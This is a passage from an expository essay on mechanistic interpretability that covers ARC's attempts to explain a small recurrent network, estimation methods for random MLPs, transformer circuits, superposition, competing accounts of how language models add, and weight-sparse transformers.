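new h₁ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x)

Unit 7 gives the amount by which the latest number falls short of the maximum. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest one, because h₂ is always one step behind. Unit 1 ignores the number before that. For the sequence 2, 5, 3 the values are as follows:

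| After reading | h₂ | h₄ | h₇ | h₆ | h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, 3 is 2 less than the maximum, 5. This is still true if we leave out the number 2, but not if we leave out the 5. These comparisons help with the task because the maximum drops only when we leave out the largest number, and it then becomes the second-largest. ARC's hand-built network with 22 hidden units computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima.

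ARC lists three gaps in its understanding. The five units above have few strong connections, but most of the other eleven have many, and ARC could not read them in the same way. Most of the trained units have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. The rules above are also rounded, and ARC has not accounted for the rounding error, which matters more for the more complicated units. Because of these gaps, ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. It posed the challenge of estimating the accuracy from the weights at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so a method has to do well on average over many noisy copies of the network or over networks from other seeds.

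### Attempts at the challenge

Several readers began studying the 432-weight network within days or weeks. One found that the activations of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely fit a linear function of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The reader acknowledged that this was far from complete by ARC's standards. The formula describes recorded activations, and no one has yet explained from the weights why it should hold.

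Martin Keane went further by setting every input to zero except the two largest. The network was then right every time, and its hidden state followed a spiral, with the angle giving the position of a number. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, indicated whether the largest or second-largest number came first. Keane also noticed that the set of ReLUs that are on at each step is quite stable after a large input. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single table.

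Someone replied asking for an estimate of the accuracy based on this, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. Keane gave more detail on the linear tables but no estimate. The simplification makes one harder to produce because it leaves out the smaller numbers. The network makes no mistakes with only two nonzero inputs, so those smaller numbers must cause its 4.7% error rate.

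In August 2026, a commenter on Paul Christiano's announcement *Returning to ARC* (2026) said that a private tool had computed the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure, with nothing left unexplained. The commenter's error rate for the ten-weight network, 1 in 12,915, agrees with ARC's analysis. But an independent sampled estimate of the first network's accuracy would need tens of billions of runs to be reliable to six decimal places. The exact match may mean that the tool sorted the errors in one sample into categories, which would add up to the right total whatever the categories were. The commenter's summary also doesn't compare how much compute the tool and sampling need, and the code was not public.

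In the same discussion, Christiano wrote about ARC's methods that "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks", and called explaining the AlgZoo models a huge milestone. This is more pessimistic than the January release, perhaps because he had in mind methods that would scale without a person studying each network. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still said that matching sampling can be surprisingly hard. ARC had not announced a solution on its blog by 12 November, so the challenge is probably still open.

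### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a feedforward network with random weights without running any inputs through it. The method uses the weights of one particular network, and the estimate is for that network, not an average over all random networks.

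The method passes a single description of all the inputs through the layers. In a wide random network, each unit's total is a sum of many small contributions, so over random inputs it roughly follows a bell curve. This makes the effect of a ReLU easy to calculate. For example, if a unit's total has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

The real distributions differ slightly from bell curves, and the method tracks these differences with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how three or more units vary together. For an exact bell curve, all cumulants from the third order on are zero. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

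Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling needs more operations than the best version of the method by a factor of the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLUs. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code. It does especially well on rare events, where its relative error was sometimes below 30% for probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to detect.

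The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, if it tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error grows no faster than (depth/width)ᴷ. For K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply that bound by 512. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd ran a public competition in 2026 to improve the method, and its first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. One participant, jamesrahenry, reported in *Predicting a network without running* that careful sampling was still the best approach for those networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units for the second phase, which restores the depth-to-width ratio of the 4-layer networks.

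### Why training makes estimation harder

The method can safely drop the higher cumulants in random networks, and so works on them, because nothing in them favours one complicated pattern over another. Training, however, can make a particular high-order pattern important. Suppose three units each output +1 or −1 equally often, and their product is always +1. Each pair is uncorrelated, so the means and covariances match those of three independent units, yet any two of them determine the third. A later unit that computes ReLU(sum − 2) is on only when all three are +1. This happens a quarter of the time, but treating the units as independent would give an estimate of an eighth. We should expect such patterns in networks trained on parity.

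Tracking every possible pattern would take far too much computation, so the estimator needs information about which ones matter. ARC calls this information "advice" and hopes to build it up during training, with a small update after each step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction in which random networks are the base case. In late 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the output weights are trained. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that there was not yet "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

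The same researcher gives a reason to watch training as well as read the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing in practice beyond what it outputs. A trained network is a program, so someone could in principle scramble its weights this way. No method that starts from the final weights could then succeed in every case. There is no evidence that ordinary training scrambles weights like this, but the possibility is a second justification for Saphra's advice to study checkpoints, since the structure may be easier to see while it is forming.

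The random-network method would suit the 432-weight network poorly even if the network were untrained. With 16 units and ten steps, the network is deep for its width, and it uses the same weights at every step. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder to analyze than feedforward ones even when their weights are random, because reusing the weights can produce complicated structure by chance.

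### What gets in the way as networks grow

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to read. The modular addition transformer has roughly 227,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the recurrent network that ARC could not explain. The transformer was easier to explain partly because the standard was less demanding. The rotation reading passed its tests without having to predict the transformer's accuracy from its weights. But the recurrent network also has features that make it harder to read.

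Depth is one reason full understanding fails as networks grow. The six wedges of the ten-weight network correspond to different combinations of units being on or off at each step. With 16 units and ten steps, there are 160 such switches and up to about 10⁴⁸ combinations. Most of these can never occur, but ARC points out that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth while the number of weights does not. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the whole network takes up 13,824 bits, and training can't have put more information into it than that. An explanation that used one bit for each of 14,000 regions would be longer than the network itself. By contrast, the modular addition transformer has just one layer of ReLUs, and most of its hidden units do variations of the same thing.

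Dense connections cause a different problem. ARC could read units 2 and 4 because they depend only on each other and the input, and then units 6 and 7 because they depend on units 2 and 4. A group of units that all depend strongly on one another has no such starting point. Keane found that almost every ablation badly damaged the network's accuracy, which suggests that the eleven unread units matter too.

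Approximation errors also build up, even where the connections are simple. If a weight in the running-maximum circuit were 0.97 and a reader rounded it to 1, the reader's account would be 3% off after one step. After ten steps, the network would have kept only 74% of a number that it remembers perfectly according to that account. Compact proofs had a similar problem when they had to assume the worst about many small errors at once. Rounding is especially harmful when the aim is to explain accuracy, because networks tend to make mistakes in close cases, where small deviations decide the answer. ARC's hand-built network is wrong 1% of the time and the trained one 4.7%, so the tidy procedure explains little about most of the trained network's mistakes.

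None of these difficulties comes from the task, since it is easy to write a short program that finds the second-largest number. Nobody knows how to write such a program for recognising a cat or continuing a conversation, so someone reading the weights of a network that does these things has no known procedure to look for. Casper's second network posed a milder version of this problem, since it apparently never learned the precise rule behind its labels.

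### Whether there is a short description to find

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Körding argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that for rich tasks the search is misguided, because networks trained on them may have no short description at all. The argument has four premises:

1. To understand a system, people need a description compact enough for them to work with.
2. A network that recognises many kinds of object has to store a great deal of detail about what those objects look like.
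3. Most of that detail cannot be compressed, so any accurate description of the trained weights will be very long.
4. The code that defines and trains such a network is short. Lillicrap and Körding put it at less than 100 lines.

They conclude that we should try to understand the architecture, objective and learning rule that people chose, not the weights that result. They draw the same lesson for neuroscience, where they expect the rules of brain development and learning to be simpler than the finished wiring.

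Some of the work on modular addition supports them, because explaining why the weights are cosines required a theorem about the objective and the architecture, not inspection of trained weights. But modular addition is not a rich task, and the success of the rotation reading doesn't count against the argument either.

The third premise needs some care, because a short recipe for producing a network is itself a kind of description. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without training examples from people. The ARC researcher quoted above points out that a short program and a random seed therefore fully determine its weights, which makes them highly compressible in the strict sense used in information theory. But computing the weights from that short description takes an enormous amount of computation, and the description doesn't help anyone understand how AlphaZero chooses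 a move. The researcher suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but quicker to run. For an image classifier, the recipe also has to include the training images, so it is not short.

ARC accepts most of the argument but rejects the first premise. It also believes that neural networks are generally too complex for a person to understand fully, but it thinks an explanation can be as long and unreadable as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. In Christiano's example of a chess program, the explanation would not teach anyone chess, but it should make it possible to predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing out the games. Surprise accounting fits this view, since it allows a longer explanation for a network that training has optimised more.

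A separate objection to the conclusion is that the recipe does not determine the procedure a network learns. The XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues all came from the same recipe, yet the successful ones can behave differently on new inputs. Predicting what a particular network will do on unfamiliar inputs therefore requires examining that network. Christiano considers this the root of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He argues that without knowing why a network works, we cannot tell which changes in its inputs would make it stop working.

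AlgZoo suggests that incompressible knowledge is not the main obstacle today. The 432-weight network doesn't need to store any facts about the world, and its task has a short solution, yet no one has managed to explain it since January. Explaining it would not refute Lillicrap and Körding, whose argument is about networks that store far more. ARC starts with the AlgZoo tasks because language models can easily do them, so completely understanding a language model will require understanding how a network does something similar.

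Christiano describes ARC's programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, even if no person could read it. He gives less than even odds that finding such an explanation is not much harder than training the network.

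## From toy tasks to language models

Predicting ordinary text is a much messier task than those in AlgZoo, but people have read very small language models almost entirely from their weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic did this for transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They hoped to find patterns that would also appear in much larger models.

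### Multiplying the tables together

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector at each position, which starts as the original embedding. This running total is called the residual stream. The individual numbers in it mean nothing by themselves, because you can rotate every vector in the stream and the model will behave the same, as long as you reverse the rotation wherever a later table of weights reads from it. This gives far more ways to change the weights without changing the model's behavior than reordering and rescaling hidden units does.

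Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by multiplying the tables on either side of the stream. Any rotation in one table cancels the reverse rotation in the next, and the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens, whose meanings are known.

The simplest case is a model with no layers, only an embedding table and an output table. Their product has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is how much the current token adds to the logit of a possible next token. For example, "Barack" adds a lot to the logit of "Obama". The model cannot use earlier tokens, so at best it matches how often each token follows every other token. The same product appears in every larger transformer, because part of the final vector comes straight from the embedding. In those models it tends to hold word pairs that more general rules of grammar don't cover.

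An attention layer adds two more products for each head:

- The query-key product has an entry for each pair of tokens, which says how strongly the head attends from the current token to an earlier one.
- The output-value product says how much the earlier token, once the head attends to it, raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

The first product determines which tokens a head attends to, and the second determines how those tokens affect the output logits. Together they link an earlier token, the current token and the next token. For example, a head can attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because other words can come between the first token and the second. A one-layer model without MLPs is a table of word pairs plus a collection of skip-trigrams.

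The two products also explain some odd mistakes. Suppose a head gives half its attention to "keep" when the current word is either "in" or "at", and full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 to both logits in either case, because what it adds depends only on the token it attends to. This favours "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The table of word pairs can lower the logit of "bay" after "in", but only by the same amount in every context. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

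Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the logit of whatever token they attend to. The researchers measured this using the eigenvalues of each head's output-value product. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model seemed to be copying. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, because such a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower a particular token's logit when the head attends to that token.

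With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each product has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say that no mystery remains about the algorithm, but they compare this understanding to knowing how to query a large database. Nobody could keep all the entries in mind. Single entries can also mislead, because one head may have a zero where another head already produces the needed effect.

### Induction heads

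In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer model used this mainly to continue repeated sequences. Take a text that begins "red fox ran to red":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | fox | ran | to | red |
| Previous token, added by a first-layer head | none | red | fox | ran | to |

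The first-layer head always attends one position back and adds information about the token there. At position 5, a second-layer head compares the current token, "red", with the third row of the table. The match is at position 2, so the head attends there and copies that token. This raises the logit of "fox", the token that followed "red" the first time. Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an induction head.

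A one-layer model can only attend to earlier tokens that often follow "red" in general. The induction head uses what followed "red" in this text, so it should work even on nonsense. In a test on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where word statistics are useless, the induction heads still attended to the right places.

They also checked the weights. If the account is right, the query-key product that passes through the first-layer head should favour identical tokens, and the output-value product should copy. Both products had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads. They later found a bug that affected one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram still shows the link between the two heads, but also that two of the induction heads use another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

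Elhage and colleagues also report that large language models form many induction heads, which connect in the same basic way to a head that attends to the previous token. This is probably the clearest case of a mechanism that people first worked out in a toy language model and then found in full-sized ones.

### MLPs and superposition

The method did not extend to complete language models because of their MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Many attention heads also exchange information with MLPs, so less than a third of the weights can be read without accounting for the MLPs.

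A reader can't multiply straight through an MLP because it contains a nonlinear function. Multiplying the weight matrices on either side of that function still shows what activates each hidden unit and, in the last layer, how the unit affects the logits. This would be enough to understand the MLP if each unit stood for one recognisable thing, as in Hinton's family trees. But Elhage and colleagues found few such units in language models, apart from some near the start of the model that respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

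They suspected superposition, the storing of more features than there are units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this when features are rare. Their simplest network squeezes a list of features into fewer numbers, then tries to recover the list using the same weights and a ReLU. With three equally important features and two stored numbers, the best arrangement is a triangle:

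- The first feature adds (1, 0) to the stored numbers.
- The second adds (−0.5, 0.87).
- The third adds (−0.5, −0.87).

To recover a feature, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's own pair, adds the products and applies the ReLU.

| Features present | Stored numbers | Totals before the ReLU | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
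| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers any single feature perfectly, because the ReLU removes the unwanted negative totals. It makes errors only when two or more features occur together. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, this happens in about one in a hundred of the cases where any feature is present, so storing a third feature is well worth the occasional error. It isn't worth it when features are common, and the trained networks then stored only as many features as the vector had dimensions. Larger networks can store many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

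An individual weight no longer has a single meaning in such a network. The first stored number is 0.5 when the first feature is present at half strength, but also when the first and second are both fully present. A unit in the next layer that should detect the second feature needs weights of −0.5 and 0.87 on the two stored numbers. Someone who looked only at the −0.5 might conclude that the unit detects the absence of the first feature. The two weights have to be read together, and recognising what they detect requires knowing the directions of the features.

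Hidden units can also compute in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* includes networks that output the absolute values of 100 inputs using 40 hidden ReLU units. An exact solution needs two units per input, as in the XOR networks that take a difference, so 40 units are enough for only 20 inputs. When the inputs were often nonzero, each unit handled a single input. As nonzero values became rarer, more units handled several inputs, and all of them did when each input was nonzero only once in a thousand cases.

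"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) describes three ways to deal with superposition: train networks that don't have it, which would probably perform worse; train a network normally and then find the directions of its features; or combine the two. Much of the later work took the second approach and looked for these directions in activations. Rare features can be found there because only a few are present at a time, so the same directions recur across many inputs. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

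*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why finding the features doesn't make the weights between them readable. In the triangle, multiplying the storing weights by the recovering weights gives the effect of each feature on each output. Each feature has a weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each of the other two. The −0.5s are a side effect of the crowding and serve no purpose, but a reader could mistake them for evidence that the features inhibit one another.

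Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. When they trained two toy networks from different seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a reader could not remove the interference by discarding small weights. Testing the effect of each weight would work in principle, but with ten million features there are 10¹⁴ pairs to test.

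Anthropic's attribution graphs map how features lead to a model's output on one prompt. They avoid most of this difficulty because few features are active on any one prompt, but a graph for one prompt does not show what the model does on others. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a whole model.

### Three accounts of how language models add

Small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on circles and combine the angles, so addition is a good test of whether findings from toy networks carry over to language models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models use no single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that they use much the same method as the small networks. Anthropic gave a third account in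 its 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | Models | Problems | What the researchers started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1-8B | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | The vectors for numbers |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3-8B and 70B | Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division | Single hidden units |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | Features learned from activations |

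Kantamneni and Tegmark first checked that their models could add. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The researchers then took a Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360 and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They also found a straight line, a direction in which the vectors rose steadily with the size of the number. Each period gives a circle, and a circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. Describing it takes nine values, two for each of the four circles and one for the line. The periods suit decimal numbers. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 has the same position as 6 and 86. In the modular networks, by contrast, the frequencies varied with the seed.

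To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced the vector for the first number with the helix's version of a different number. For example, they might run 20 + 59 with the helix's version of 36 in place of 20, and measure how much the logit for 95 rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the new answer's logit by 7.21 on average. The real vector for the new number raised it by 8.34, an approximation using the nine main directions of variation by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09.

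They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They also fitted waves and straight lines to the inputs of 4,587 important hidden units, about 1% of the total. With all other units held at their averages, the fitted inputs gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones.

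Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, but their evidence doesn't distinguish it from the Pizza, because they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They hypothesize that the MLPs use the usual trigonometric identities. The helix also doesn't fully account for how the models represent numbers, since it did worse than the nine main directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

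Nikankin and colleagues studied what makes each hidden unit respond. In Llama 3-8B, about 200 units in each of 16 middle and late layers were enough to get most arithmetic answers right, although the important units differed between operations. Many of them followed simple rules. One unit responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, these include the correct answer, 158, whose logit is also raised slightly by units that follow other rules. The researchers call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

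The researchers sorted the important units into types of rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is in this range", and could place 91% of them. A unit matched a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems that fit the rule. Disabling all the units of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because each answer depends on several rules. The researchers chose the types after looking at the units, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the model.

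They also followed Pythia through its training, as Saphra recommends. The rules accumulated gradually from the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic reasonably well, and disabling them lowered accuracy at every stage. They found no sign of an earlier, different mechanism, or of a sudden change like the jump in the modular networks.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs with features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features led to the answer. On 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the sum's rough size, about 92. Another group responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs left the last-digit group unaffected, which supports the view that the two paths are separate.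 The substitute's average reconstruction error is about 22%, so it may miss some of the real computation.

### Where the accounts conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, and both teams found that MLPs at the last position perform most of the computation. Part of their disagreement is about how to describe it. A unit that responds when the sum is even can be described as following a simple rule or a wave with period 2. Similarly, a slow wave with a threshold picks out a range of numbers. Anthropic's account also looks like a bag of heuristics, since it has separate rules for size and last digit, but its researchers point out that these resemble the slow and fast waves of the helix. Anthropic's account also resembles McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, in which only the right answer belongs to every approximate coset.

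The accounts differ about whether the model forms the complete sum before answering. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J has a helix for the sum by about layer 18, and the remaining layers read from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe many units that each push the answer a little, with no central result. In Haiku, almost no features represented the full answer until the very last layers. The models might differ, or the helix might be many partial answers added together.

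The waves and the rules also describe the hidden units differently. If waves are the right description, the same few periods should predict how a unit responds to sums outside the fitted set. Some of Haiku's features, such as those for sums that start with particular digits, don't fit this well. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 75% and Nikankin and colleagues' 91% can't show which description is better, because the first measures preserved performance and the second counts labelled units. A fair comparison would replace the same units in the same model with each description in turn.

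The circles have carried over from the toy networks, as has the use of several at once, but the complete procedure has not. He and colleagues derived the sum from the MLPs' weights in a small network, but none of these three accounts does so for a language model. They all depend on activations and interventions. They also may not apply to every language model. In the open models these teams studied, each number was a single token, but Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so it must need further steps to combine them.

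### Whether to aim for full understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team was led by Neel Nanda, who had also led the work on the modular addition transformer. Its post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measuring progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for the real goal, such as getting a model to reveal something it has learned to hide.

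The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. It accepts that curiosity-driven work can be very effective but warns that researchers can get lost in it. It advises them to set a time limit, start in a setting that is likely to be useful and validate their findings on a proxy task. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda emphasised tasks that address safety problems in today's models. By these standards, a complete reading of a toy network can at most provide ideas, and these count as progress only once they help with a real model.

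*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, defended the older aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really going on. Gao argues that the field has made plenty of progress, citing the increasingly simple and rigorously tested circuits that researchers have found, including some in networks trained to have few connections. On this view, completely explaining a small network is a step towards the goal even if the explanation has no immediate use.

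Others objected to judging research by its expected uses. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that proxy tasks favour the wrong work, because methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, yet have to beat them on the same measure. Research is then selected for scoring well rather than for producing understanding.

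Induction heads support Gao's side, because researchers learned from the two-layer model what to look for in large ones. Addition supports the pragmatists' side at least as much as it supports Gao's. Knowing how small networks add helped Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret the circles, but it did not lead to an agreed account of how a language model adds two-digit numbers, a task far simpler than most of what people use these models for.

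The skip-trigram errors could serve both aims. Elhage and colleagues found them while trying to understand a toy model completely, yet anyone can use the weights to predict particular wrong phrases and then look for them in the model's output. A pragmatist would want to know how much such errors matter in practice. Elhage and colleagues raised that question in 2021, but did not measure how much the errors worsened their models' predictions or whether larger models still make them.

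## Training or splitting networks so that their weights can be read

Individual weights in an ordinarily trained network mean little on their own, partly because of superposition. Some researchers therefore train networks to be easier to read, such as the networks with few connections that Leo Gao cited in defence of the ambitious aim. Others split the weights of an ordinary trained network into simpler parts.

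### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each hidden unit can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

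The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it after they froze everything else at its average value.

In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections and works in two steps:

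1. In the first MLP, one unit is active for an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head finds the place where the first of these units was active and copies the value of the other. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

After `print("hello`, for example, the head attends to `("`, copies a positive value and raises the logit of the double quotation mark. The two units and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not used for this task. Only some parts of the circuit kept the same meaning across all the training text.

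Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another one, with `]]`. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete network and ordinary transformers of similar ability did make this mistake. This is good evidence for the reading, which correctly predicted errors on inputs outside the original task.

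On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well. However, a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making the network wider without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each explanation took about a day.

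A sparse transformer is a substitute for an ordinary one, so explaining it does not explain the models people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra tables that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change into the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit in another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers consider these results preliminary.

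### Circuits created by the search

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. A similar circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. Predicting stories doesn't require the nonsense circuit, so the search probably created it by choosing what to remove.

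The search could also change what a unit did. One unit responded to male names in the complete network but to female names in the extracted circuit. In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only pairs of names with different genders, and 77 searches succeeded. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, as they would be if they picked the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The complete network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender pairs.

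Drori set the removed parts to zero instead of their averages, and suspects that using averages would give larger but more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training. It also does not affect the bracket prediction, because that prediction held in the complete network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

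### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not search for circuits at all. They asked whether a short description could tell when a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally sees. Their automated method has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
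2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions that try to pick out such places.
3. Restore the weight only where a function applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore the weight only where the function does not apply, and measure again.

A function passes if it repairs at least 75% of the damage in step 3 and at most 25% in step 4, and applies to no more than half of the text. A function that picked 40% of places at random would fail, because it would repair about 40% in step 3 and 60% in step 4. For one weight in the sparse Python model, the passing function tests whether the current token is "import" or "from".

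The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs of four models and tested the best function for each on new text. A stricter test used ten separate samples of new text and required a reliably high average score.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
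| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12% to 31%, which matches none of the paper's detailed results. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for ordinary ones, consistent with the middle column.

A single weight in an ordinary network rarely has much effect, which makes it harder to describe. This explains part of the gap between ordinary and sparse models, but the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

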